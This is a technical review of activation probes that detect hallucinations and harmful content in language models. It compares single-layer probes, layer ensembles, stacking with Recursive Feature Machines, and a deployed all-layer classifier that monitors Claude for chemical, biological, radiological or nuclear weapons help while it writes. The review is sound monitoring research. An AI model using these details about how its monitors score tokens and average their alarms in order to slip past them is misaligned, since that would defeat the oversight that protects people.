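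4. A linear classifier turns the final summary vector into a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

Training adjusts all these parts together. The third step is what distinguishes CLAP from simpler combinations. Leaving out some details, the encoder computes

$$c' = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell\, V z_\ell, \qquad a_\ell = \frac{\exp\!\big(Qc\cdot Kz_\ell/\sqrt{128}\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\big(Qc\cdot Kz_m/\sqrt{128}\big)},$$

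where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The weights $a_\ell$ depend on the activations, so CLAP can rely on layer 12 for one answer and layer 25 for another. A layer ensemble or a concatenation probe applies the same weights to every answer.

This flexibility takes about 1.1 million parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model, some 270 times as many as a linear probe on one layer. The added computation is small, though. In the workshop version of their paper, Suresh and colleagues put it at about 40 million operations per answer, while the model itself needs roughly 14 billion for each token.

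### CLAP's results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, which answered trivia questions, real search queries and yes-or-no reasoning questions from memory. CLAP's average AUROC across the models was 0.788, compared with 0.775 for a linear probe on the last layer. The gain ranged from 0.001 on Vicuna-7B to 0.025 on Gemma-2B.

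The last layer is a weak baseline. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it did no better than a randomly chosen layer, so some of CLAP's advantage may come from having access to better layers. A probe on a single attention head, selected using validation data, beat CLAP on Gemma-2B by 0.735 to 0.727.

Changing the training data and how it was batched raised scores more than attention over layers did. Suresh and colleagues also sampled eight or ten more varied answers to each question, some right and some wrong, and tested the probes on such answers. Adding answers like these to the training data raised CLAP's average from 0.779 to 0.845 and the last-layer linear probe's from 0.770 to 0.830. On Llama-7B, putting all the answers to a question into the same training batch, instead of shuffling them, raised CLAP from 0.813 to 0.899 and the linear probe from 0.775 to 0.888. When both were trained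 on these grouped batches, CLAP's attention over layers improved on the linear probe by about 0.01.

Such a difference still has some practical value. In one application, the model answers a question, then answers again with another decoding method if the probe flags a hallucination. On Alpaca-7B, this gave 53.4% correct answers with CLAP and 51.6% with the last-layer linear probe.

To test CLAP on unfamiliar data, Suresh and colleagues added questions about cities, athletes' birth dates and film casts, then formed twenty pairs in which the training and test sets differed. They compared CLAP with several ways of using a separate linear probe on each layer. The table gives CLAP's relative gain in AUROC, in per cent.

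| Model | Over the last layer | Over the layer most accurate on validation data | Over the most confident layer for each answer | Over a majority vote of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |

CLAP's advantage over the most accurate layer averages 1.4%, or about 0.01 for a probe with an AUROC of 0.7. Its advantage over the most confident layer is half that, and CLAP did worse on two models. Its advantage over the majority vote is larger, but majority voting is a crude ensemble. Each layer votes yes or no, so a near-certain prediction counts as much as a borderline one. Comparing CLAP with an average of the layers' scores would have been a harder test.

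Another comparison isolates the attention mechanism. Suresh and colleagues shortened each layer's vector as in CLAP, but joined the results end to end and trained a linear classifier on them. On Llama-7B, this concatenation probe slightly outperformed CLAP on the kinds of questions it was trained on, for example by 0.826 to 0.820 on trivia. On questions about cities, CLAP did better with a similar number of parameters, by 0.574 to 0.568 after training on trivia and by 0.558 to 0.544 after training on search queries. These gains are no larger than the spread between training runs, and all four scores are close to chance, although Suresh and colleagues call the gains significant.

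The result also depends heavily on the model. On Gemma-2B, a CLAP probe trained on trivia scored 0.790 on the city questions, compared with 0.723 for a probe that attends over tokens at one layer, although the single-layer probe had done better on trivia. The spread between runs was about 0.04, so the advantage may be real, but it comes from one pair of datasets.

### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues give each model ready-made factual and hallucinated responses to process instead of having it write its own. The probes receive the model's activations at the last token. Using ready-made responses removes differences caused by how a model generates text, which makes the geometry of the activations easier to study but the task less like real monitoring.

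LayerMix starts by training a logistic regression on every layer, with a strong penalty on large weights. It scores each layer by five-fold cross-validation: it splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats this until each part has served as the test. It keeps the five layers with the highest average AUROC, retrains a probe on each with all the training data, and averages their probabilities:

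$$\hat p = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell\in\text{top 5}} \sigma(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

LayerMix usually chooses adjacent layers. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it chose layers 17 to 21, each of which scored above 0.93 alone. Scoring all the layers and training the final probes took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The other two datasets contain dialogues.

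| Method | TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) | HaluEval (20,000) | FaithDial (5,848) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| All layers averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

LayerMix's advantage of 0.002 over the best single layer is tiny, though statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The best single layer was chosen in hindsight, so the comparison slightly understates the advantage LayerMix would have in practice. The number of layers also makes little difference, with scores between 0.952 and 0.954 when keeping three, five, seven or ten.

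CLAP's lower score needs to be interpreted with more caution. Suresh and colleagues built CLAP for answers that a model has generated itself, and Lee and colleagues tested it outside that setting. They also used three-fold cross-validation for CLAP, so it was trained on two thirds of the data in each round, while the other methods were trained on four fifths. CLAP also has far more parameters to fit. It trails LayerMix by 0.046 on TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset, by 0.022 on FaithDial and by only 0.009 on HaluEval, the largest. We would expect this pattern if CLAP mainly lacked data, although the datasets differ in other ways too. The table is good evidence that a plain average is the better choice with a few thousand examples of this type, but it doesn't show which design would do better with ten times as many, or on generated answers.

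The penalty on large weights may also favour the simpler probes. On instruction-tuned versions of the three models, strengthening the penalty raised the best single-layer probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957, and LayerMix then reached 0.960. Tuning the penalty therefore helped about seven times as much as averaging five layers. If a carefully regularised ensemble is compared with a loosely regularised single-layer probe, the whole difference could easily look like a benefit of using several layers.

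Lee and colleagues also tried concatenating three layers, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the model's depth. The resulting probe scored 0.870, compared with 0.941 for the middle layer alone. This is hard to interpret because the concatenated vector includes the middle layer, so a well-tuned probe could have given the other two no weight and scored about 0.94. Overfitting is one possible reason, but Suresh and colleagues' concatenation probe used every layer and performed well, so the cause may be poor tuning.

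### The value of not having to know the best layer

Lee and colleagues present LayerMix mainly as a way to match the best layer without knowing which one it is. The gain of 0.002 understates how useful this is. A random layer scored 0.918 on average, and a layer a quarter of the way through the model scored 0.910. Using the middle layer was the best simple rule, but LayerMix beat it by 0.013 and produced 15–20% fewer false positives when both caught 90% of the hallucinations.

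Most of that benefit probably comes from the cross-validation. Once LayerMix has scored every layer, a user could keep only the top one. Lee and colleagues list the best layer as the one-layer case of their method, with the same 0.952. If cross-validation finds that layer, or one about as good, averaging adds only another 0.002. Choosing layers by performance also matters more than using several. The five layers with the largest standardised difference between the two classes' averages were scattered through the model, and their ensemble scored 0.943, less than the best layer alone.

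### Why averaging adds so little

Suppose each of $K$ layers has a probe whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Let $d'$ be the difference between the average scores of hallucinated and factual answers, and assume it is the same for every layer. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two layers' probes within a class. When $r$ is high, the probes tend to score the same factual answers too high.

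Averaging the scores leaves the difference between the classes at $d'$. The variance of the average is the sum of $K$ variances of 1 and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $r$, divided by $K^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar S) = \frac{K + K(K-1)r}{K^2} = \frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

Dividing $d'$ by the square root of this variance gives the separation of the averaged score,

$$d'_K = d'\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}},$$

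and, as before, $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'_K/\sqrt{2})$ for normally distributed scores.

If $d'=1.5$, one layer alone has an AUROC of 0.856. With six layers and $r=0.9$, the square root is $\sqrt{6/5.5}\approx1.04$, which raises $d'$ to 1.57 and AUROC to 0.866. With six layers and $r=0.5$, the square root is $\sqrt{6/3.5}\approx1.31$, which raises $d'$ to 1.96 and AUROC to 0.918.

| Correlation of errors | 2 layers | 6 layers | Unlimited layers |
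|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.933 |

The last column follows from the limit $d'_K \to d'/\sqrt{r}$. At a correlation of 0.9, an unlimited number of layers adds only 0.012, and half of that comes from the second layer. This fits the LayerMix finding that averaging three layers works about as well as averaging ten.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the correlation between LayerMix's layers. An AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.35 and 0.954 to 2.38, an increase of about 1.2%. If all five layers were as good as the best one, this would imply $r\approx0.97$. The other four are slightly weaker, so the true correlation is lower. If the average separation of the five were 3% below the best layer's, $r$ would be about 0.90, which would still mean that these neighbouring layers share most of their errors.

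Layers of unequal quality make averaging less attractive still. Suppose that the better of two layers has separation $d_1$ and the other $d_2$. Their plain average beats the better layer only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2(1+r)}-1 .$$

Averaging two layers beats using the better one alone only if the weaker layer has at least 95% of the better one's separation at $r=0.9$, or 73% at $r=0.5$. An ensemble should therefore include a mediocre layer only if its errors are fairly independent of the other layers' errors.

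This can explain why averaging every layer hurt performance on one of Lee and colleagues' datasets but not on another. On TruthfulQA, a layer at a quarter of the model's depth scored 0.855, which corresponds to 68% of the best layer's separation. On the two dialogue datasets, a layer at the same depth had about 89%. Averaging all layers scored 0.024 lower than the best layer on TruthfulQA and 0.004 lower on HaluEval, but 0.004 higher on FaithDial, where it also scored slightly higher than LayerMix. The overall mean of 0.944 for all layers mostly reflects TruthfulQA.

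### An average over every layer that did work

*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later found larger gains from averaging all the layers. It tested six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets of true and false statements. At each layer, the researchers trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head and kept the best one. Their detector averages the raw scores of the selected probes across all layers.

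The average beat the best single layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052. Guo and colleagues chose the single layer using only the training data, as an operator would have to. The choice was often unstable, and for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, five overlapping training sets led to five different layers. But the average also did better where every training set led to the same layer, so its advantage doesn't come only from avoiding a badly chosen layer.

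The errors of Guo and colleagues' probes were much less correlated than those of LayerMix's probes. Guo and colleagues split each score's variance into a part that all layers share and a part specific to each layer, which implies an average correlation $r$ of about 0.37 to 0.64. For Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset with the largest gains, $r$ is 0.58, and the formula predicts that averaging 32 layers multiplies a typical layer's separation by 1.30. The measured increase was 16%, but this was relative to the selected layer, which is better than a typical one.

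Two differences from LayerMix probably explain the lower correlation. Guo and colleagues averaged over the full depth, which includes layers that are far apart, whereas LayerMix uses five neighbouring layers. They also used the output of a single head, often only 128 numbers, instead of the residual stream. Each layer computes its head outputs afresh, while the residual stream accumulates across layers. When they tried the residual stream, its all-layer average was about as good on two datasets and around 0.02 better on the third. That test compared only averages, so it doesn't show how much of the gain over a single layer would remain with the residual stream.

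Guo and colleagues also asked whether learned weights would improve on equal ones. Fisher's discriminant, a classical method for choosing linear weights, sets them to $\Sigma^{-1}d$, where $d$ lists each layer's separation between the classes and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the layers' scores. It favours layers that separate the classes well and make independent errors. With perfect knowledge of $d$ and $\Sigma$, no other linear weighting would separate the classes better relative to the noise.

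In practice, the weights must be estimated from data, and 32 layers already require 528 variances and covariances. Fisher's weights scored 0.896 on average and equal weights 0.897, and their scores never differed by more than 0.008. When Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from only a sixteenth of the training data, Fisher's weights scored lower than equal weights in every case, by up to 0.092. Pulling the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern recovered most of this loss but gave scores almost no higher than those of equal weights.

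Guo and colleagues found that the plain average beat a method that learns how to combine layers in 23 of 24 comparisons. They didn't test CLAP, so this is indirect evidence about it. CLAP has far more parameters to estimate, and its weights can also vary from answer to answer. An attention mechanism could still win if different kinds of hallucination showed up at different depths, since no fixed set of weights would then suit every answer. None of these experiments directly varied the depth at which hallucinations showed up.

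### The signal within one layer

Lee and colleagues argue that complicated probes are unnecessary because of the geometry of the activations. They start from the mean-shift direction,

$$\delta = \mu_1-\mu_0,$$

the difference between the average activation for hallucinated and for factual responses. Projecting each activation onto this one direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. After they removed the direction from the activations, AUROC fell to 0.499.

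The large fall is almost mathematically certain because, without $\delta$, both classes have the same average in the training data, so the best weights for a logistic regression are all zero. Better evidence for simplicity is that a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units stayed within 0.002 of the linear one in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

The full linear probe scored 0.952, so the mean shift alone misses a good deal. The other directions help even though the two classes have the same average along them. If part of the noise along $\delta$ also appears in another direction, the probe can subtract it. Learning which noise to subtract takes a lot of data in some 4,000 dimensions, so the way a probe handles the noise matters:

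- Linear discriminant analysis with a simplified noise estimate scored 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between the single direction and the full probe.
- Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, cut the full probe from 0.952 to 0.790. It magnifies thousands of directions that contain little except noise.
- A probe on a two-dimensional subspace, chosen using the labels, scored 0.910, and one on five dimensions 0.941.
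- Keeping the 100 directions of greatest variance, without regard to the labels, gave 0.929.

Handling the noise well within one layer raises the separation, $d'$, from about 1.37 to 2.35, or by 72%. Averaging five layers then adds 1.2%. At least on this data, improving the probe on a single layer helps far more than averaging over several layers.

With 200 or fewer labelled examples, a probe restricted to three dimensions beat the full probe because it had less noise to fit, but the full probe was better with 500 or more. An operator with only a few dozen confirmed cases of some danger should therefore probably reduce the number of dimensions before considering extra layers.

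### Larger models, other datasets and generated text

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on 25 models from five families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Detection mostly improved with model size. On TruthfulQA, the best single layer scored 0.865 in Qwen2-0.5B and 0.979 in Llama-3.1-70B. LayerMix matched or beat the best layer in 72 of 75 cases, but its advantage did not grow with model size. The average gain was about 0.004 for models below 2 billion parameters and 0.002 for those with 14 billion or more. Larger models generally score closer to 1 already, which leaves less room for improvement, so the two gains may reflect a similar reduction in noise.

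All these scores come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The mean-shift directions of different datasets are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12. Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination. To support this, they split TruthfulQA by topic and found a similarity of 0.85 between the two halves. But both halves have the same format and style, so the high similarity could also arise because the probes partly learned those.

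Probes therefore need new labels for each new dataset. Lee and colleagues adapted a single-layer probe on Mistral-7B with 500 examples from the target dataset, but its AUROC still averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset.

Transfer from ready-made answers to a model's own answers was worse. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues took the mean-shift direction from ready-made TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and the direction that separated the generated answers was almost unrelated to the original one. The pilot used one model and a single direction, not the full LayerMix method. But if the directions at other layers transfer as badly, averaging them won't help, as in the earlier toy model.

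Averaging can work on generated answers if the probes are trained on such answers. Guo and colleagues trained their all-layer average on labels for each model's own TruthfulQA answers, and it predicted errors before the model began writing. Its AUROC was between 0.712 and 0.810, well below the 0.942 that LayerMix achieved on ready-made answers to questions from the same benchmark.

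## Extracting features at every layer and training a second predictor on them

A plain average gives every layer's probe the same weight. Stacking trains a second predictor on the layers' outputs, which can learn to weight some layers more than others. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin developed a version for language models, which they first posted in 2025 as "Aggregate and conquer". The final version, "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). Much of the paper concerns steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes, but the same directions can also serve as detectors.

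### From activations to a second predictor

The method has four steps:

1. At every layer $\ell$, train a predictor that separates the labelled examples using that layer's activations $h_\ell$.
2. Extract a few concept directions $v_{\ell 1},\dots,v_{\ell k}$ from each predictor. These are the directions along which its output changes most.
3. Project each activation onto its layer's directions, which gives $k$ numbers $v_{\ell j}\cdot h_\ell$ per layer, and join the numbers from all $L$ layers into one list.
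4. Train a second predictor on these lists of $kL$ numbers.

Beaglehole and colleagues mostly used two directions per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, this gives the second predictor 64 numbers per example, compared with 131,072 if the raw activations were joined.

The second predictor trains on validation examples that the layer predictors haven't seen, because overfitting would make every layer look reliable on the layer predictors' own training examples. A useless layer's scores are poor on the held-out examples, so the second predictor can learn to ignore them.

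If both stages are linear and each layer contributes one direction, the final score is

$$s = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell\,(v_\ell\cdot h_\ell),$$

which is a layer ensemble with unequal weights. The second stage then fits only 33 numbers for a 32-layer model. Guo and colleagues found that learned weights did no better than equal ones, at least when they trained and tested on the same kind of data. Stacking therefore needs some other advantage, such as layers of very unequal quality or a second predictor that can use nonlinear combinations.

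### The Recursive Feature Machine

The predictor at each layer can be an ordinary linear or logistic regression. Beaglehole and colleagues also used the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), an algorithm from a 2024 *Science* paper. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes an example training set of 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones.

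An RFM starts with kernel regression, which scores a new activation $x$ by comparing it with every training example $x_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,z)=\exp\!\big(-(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)\big).$$

This is one common choice of kernel, without its scaling constant. Training examples closer to $x$ have more influence, and the matrix $M$ determines how closeness is measured. The coefficients are given by $\alpha=(K+\mu I)^{-1}y$. Here $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training examples, $y$ contains the labels, and $\mu$ is a penalty that limits overfitting.

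At first $M$ is the identity matrix, so all 4,096 dimensions contribute equally to the distance, and differences that have nothing to do with the concept can swamp the ones that do. The algorithm then computes the gradient of $f$ at each training example, which indicates how the prediction would respond to a small change in each dimension. It replaces $M$ with the average gradient outer product:

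$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

Substituting this into the kernel shows what it does to distances:

$$(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(x-z)\big)^2 .$$

Two activations now count as far apart only if they differ in ways that affect the prediction. The algorithm refits the regression with the new distances and recomputes $M$, repeating both steps for eight rounds at each layer. The top eigenvectors of the final $M$ are the concept directions.

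For a linear predictor $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so $M=ww^\top$ yields only the direction $w$. An RFM can do better when the label depends on a combination of features. Suppose one feature, $x_1$, is positive for affirmative sentences and negative for negated ones, while another, $x_2$, is positive when the underlying fact holds. A sentence is true when the two signs agree, so truth depends on the product $x_1x_2$. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, neither correlates with the product, so the best least-squares linear fit gives every sentence the same score. But the gradient of the product is $(x_2,x_1,0,\dots,0)$, and averaging the gradient's outer product gives a matrix with ones in the first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the algorithm recovers both features.

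A linear second predictor can't multiply the extracted features together. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore kept only one direction per layer when they combined RFMs with a linear or logistic second stage, and several when the second stage was also an RFM.

The training takes little computing power and data. UC San Diego reports that finding a concept's patterns and steering the model towards it took under a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 examples.

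### Results on hallucinations

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the best aggregate and the best single-layer probe on each dataset. The ± figures are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, aggregate | Llama-3.1-8B, single layer | Gemma-2-9B, aggregate | Gemma-2-9B, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 0.3 |
| FAVA | 68.4 | 63.9 | 66.4 ± 4.0 | 58.3 ± 5.9 |
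| HaluEval-Wild | 66.7 | 70.2 | 65.9 ± 6.9 | 66.5 ± 6.5 |

The wide intervals on the last two datasets are about what we would expect from chance differences between random test sets of 100 passages (FAVA) or 50 queries (HaluEval-Wild). Beaglehole and colleagues averaged over 20 such splits, so the averages are more precise than the width of the intervals would imply. But the splits all draw on the same 460 passages and 600 queries, so each average still has an uncertainty of about two percentage points, by a rough binomial estimate. The aggregate's 4.5-point lead on FAVA and its 3.5-point deficit on HaluEval-Wild could both be real, but neither is well established.

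The HaluEval result is more precise but harder to interpret. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the question-answering part of *HaluEval* by taking questions with known answers and having ChatGPT write a plausible wrong answer to each. The correct answers are often a name or a single word, and the invented ones tend to be longer. TurnTrout (2025) points out in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that this makes the benchmark easy to game. Calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* also reports an AUROC of 0.973 for a classifier that uses only surface features of the text.

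So the best aggregate on Gemma did slightly worse than a rule that counts characters, and the best one on Llama did slightly better. Activations surely contain information about length, and training on these answers rewards a probe for using it. The same problem is less severe in the HaluEval dialogues on which Lee and colleagues tested LayerMix, where the best length rule is 82.6% accurate.

The task in FAVA is to detect whether a passage contains errors such as a wrong name, an invented entity or an unverifiable claim. Here too, the advantage over other methods depends on the model. On Gemma, LLM-Check, an earlier hallucination detector, reached 68.0%, slightly above the best aggregate, but the aggregate had the higher F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

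In HaluEval-Wild, unlike the other two tasks, the detector receives a user's query without an answer and has to sort it into one of six types that tend to provoke hallucinations, such as queries that contain errors or require complex reasoning. The second predictor also had the least data on this task. Beaglehole and colleagues extracted six RFM directions per layer for the six types, which gives 252 numbers per query for Gemma's 42 layers, but they had only 250 validation queries for training the second stage. Accuracy was 58.5% with an RFM as the second stage and 65.9% with linear regression and one direction per layer, or 42 numbers per query. The best single-layer RFM scored 66.4%. Overfitting in the second stage would explain this pattern well.

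The RFM's nonlinearity made little difference on HaluEval, where the best single-layer RFM on Gemma scored 89.4% and the best logistic regression 90.9%. It may help more on FAVA, where the corresponding scores were 58.3% and 53.3%.

### Harmful requests, toxic messages and false statements

Beaglehole and colleagues also tested three models on AgentHarm (is this request to an AI agent harmful?), ToxicChat (is this message to a chatbot toxic?) and TruthGen (is this statement true?). The table shows F1 scores, with the best aggregate first and the best single-layer probe second. The ± figures are standard errors. Beaglehole and colleagues reported none for AgentHarm, where they used one fixed training set and one fixed test set.

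| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.815 / 0.814 | 0.788 / 0.736 | 0.847 / 0.850 |
| ToxicChat | 0.729 ± 0.016 / 0.648 ± 0.015 | 0.710 ± 0.007 / 0.676 ± 0.027 | 0.754 ± 0.007 / 0.734 ± 0.014 |
| TruthGen | 0.890 ± 0.005 / 0.887 ± 0.005 | 0.888 ± 0.011 / 0.881 ± 0.014 | 0.907 ± 0.008 / 0.909 ± 0.010 |

Only ToxicChat shows a gain on all three models. On TruthGen, the differences are smaller than the standard errors. The aggregates also had more chances to score best, since the comparison includes five combinations of first and second stage but only three main types of single-layer probe.

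Larger models generally had higher scores but gained less from aggregation. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the gain on ToxicChat fell from 0.081 to 0.020, and tiny gains on the other two datasets became tiny losses. On AgentHarm, the accuracies imply that the best single-layer probe on the 70B model classified 300 of 352 requests correctly, and the best aggregate 296. One pair of models, especially from different Llama releases, is not enough to establish a trend, but LayerMix's advantage did not grow with model size.

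Stacking helped much more when the single-layer probe was poor. With linear regression on the 70B model, the best single layer scored 0.669 on AgentHarm, compared with 0.783 on the 8B model. Adding a second linear regression over all the layers raised the 70B score to 0.825. Logistic regression on the 8B model improved from 0.564 to 0.720. In both cases, a single-layer RFM did about as well as the aggregate or better, scoring 0.850 on the 70B model and 0.814 on the 8B model. An operator who could try several kinds of probe on one layer would therefore have gained little from adding the other layers.

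For AgentHarm, Beaglehole and colleagues trained both stages on the benchmark's validation set. Normally the two stages are trained on separate data, so that the second predictor doesn't rely too heavily on layers that look more reliable than they are. The aggregates still did reasonably well.

Prompting GPT-4o to judge the text worked less well than the probes on two of the datasets. It scored 0.127 on AgentHarm and 0.544 on ToxicChat, but its 0.899 on TruthGen was close to the probes' scores. A classifier built specifically for ToxicChat scored 0.772 on that dataset, higher than any of the probes.

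### A test on a different kind of hallucination

Beaglehole and colleagues tested whether the detectors still work after a distribution shift. They trained the layer predictors on HaluEval's question-answering data and tested the complete detectors on its "general" part, which consists of ChatGPT's responses to ordinary user requests.

The two differ greatly. In the first, ChatGPT was instructed to write falsehoods, and did so in a few words. In the second, it was answering requests, often at length, and three people judged each response. Li and colleagues kept the 5,000 requests for which ChatGPT's repeated responses differed most, because they expected more hallucinations there. Their annotators also counted irrelevant and unverifiable content as hallucination, and found hallucinations in 19.5% of the responses.

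On Llama-3.1-8B, the best aggregate reached an accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 82.0% for the best single layer. For logistic probes, aggregation raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.8%. The results on Gemma are similar:

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Question answering | General responses |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 90.9 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.6 |
| Logistic regression at both stages | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 80.2 ± 0.3 |
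| RFM, best single layer | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 83.0 ± 0.2 |
| RFM, then linear regression | 90.2 ± 0.3 | 85.0 ± 0.2 |
| Main direction of difference between paired examples, best single layer | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 83.2 ± 0.3 |

Aggregation improved logistic probes by 1.5 points on the familiar data and 7.4 points on the new data. This looks like good evidence that extra layers help most when the data change.

Accuracy can be misleading here, because a detector that never raises an alarm would also do fairly well. Its accuracy depends on how many of the test responses contain hallucinations, and the published scores allow a rough estimate. If $E$ is a detector's error rate, then the share of all responses that it correctly flags is

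$$\text{TP} = \frac{F_1\,E}{2\,(1-F_1)} .$$

Applying this to all the detectors tested on Gemma implies that between 21% and 33% of the test responses contained hallucinations, somewhat more than in the full set. A detector that never flagged a hallucination would therefore be 67–79% accurate, and the single-layer logistic probes, at 71.0% and 72.8%, may have been no better.

The aggregate must have been better at telling hallucinations from sound responses, because a lower alarm threshold alone would normally have caused many more false alarms. On Gemma, the single-layer logistic probe had an F1 of 0.342, which means that it correctly flagged about 7% of all responses. The aggregate's F1 of 0.602 means that it correctly flagged 15%. By the same arithmetic, its false alarms rose by only about half a percentage point of all responses.

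The experiment can't show that the improvement came from having more layers. The second predictor trains on validation data, which in this test came from the general responses. Beaglehole and colleagues split that part of HaluEval evenly, which gave the second predictor about 2,250 labelled examples of the same kind it would be tested on. Only the layer predictors were trained on a different kind of data. The validation labels may also have helped to choose the best single layer, but picking one layer out of 42 uses far less information than fitting a weight for each.

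Labels from the new data can greatly improve performance by themselves. In the earlier toy model, averaging four inverted probes gave an AUROC of 0.16, but a second predictor trained on such labels would give all four probes negative weights and reach 0.84.

To separate the two effects, one could train the second predictor only on question-answering data and then test it on the general responses. It might do badly, as the last row of the Gemma table suggests. The method that fitted the question-answering data worst was the best single-layer method on the general responses, while logistic regression, which fitted that data much better, lost 18 points. If the layer predictors partly detect answer length, a second predictor trained on the same type of data would give the most weight to the layers that represent length most clearly, whether or not those layers transfer.

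The experiment better supports a more modest use of stacking, adapting old probes to new data with some new labels. With one direction per layer, the second stage fits 43 parameters on Gemma, compared with 3,585 for a new linear probe on a single layer, so it should need fewer examples. But 2,250 labels may well be enough to train a good new probe from scratch, since Lee and colleagues' full single-layer probes overtook their low-dimensional ones at around 500. The case for stacking would be strongest with perhaps 50 or 100 labels from the new data. But the second predictor could overfit with so few, as the HaluEval-Wild results suggest, and a plain average with an adjusted threshold might be safer.

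## Reading all layers at once in a deployed harm classifier

Stacking reduces each layer to a few numbers, which suits an operator with few labelled examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can generate training examples in bulk, so it can train one linear probe on the full activations of every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this concatenation probe and the system that uses it to look for conversations in which Claude is helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every conversation, and a separate language model, fine-tuned to classify text, checks those with high scores.

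### Scoring a response while the model writes it

At token $t$, the probe joins the activations of all $L$ layers end to end and applies one set of weights:

$$\psi_t = [h_{1,t};\,h_{2,t};\,\dots;\,h_{L,t}], \qquad z_t = w\cdot\psi_t + b .$$

The logistic function then turns $z_t$ into a probability that the exchange is harmful. All this happens while Claude is still writing, since a warning after the last token would come too late. But over a response of 2,000 tokens, the probe has 2,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and a single one would block the rest of the answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

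$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k} .$$

If one token scores 12 and the 15 before it score −4 each, the average is −3, which is still on the harmless side. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 would average 3. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It mixes each new score into a running value, so the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

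The training labels don't match this task well. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an exchange from its beginning. Suppose that two exchanges open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would count the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes its probability towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest averaged scores:

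$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}} .$$

Here $y$ is the label and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. If three positions in a harmful exchange have averaged scores of −5, −5 and 3, the third gets 99.93% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss, as long as its score rises once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, where a false alarm would occur.

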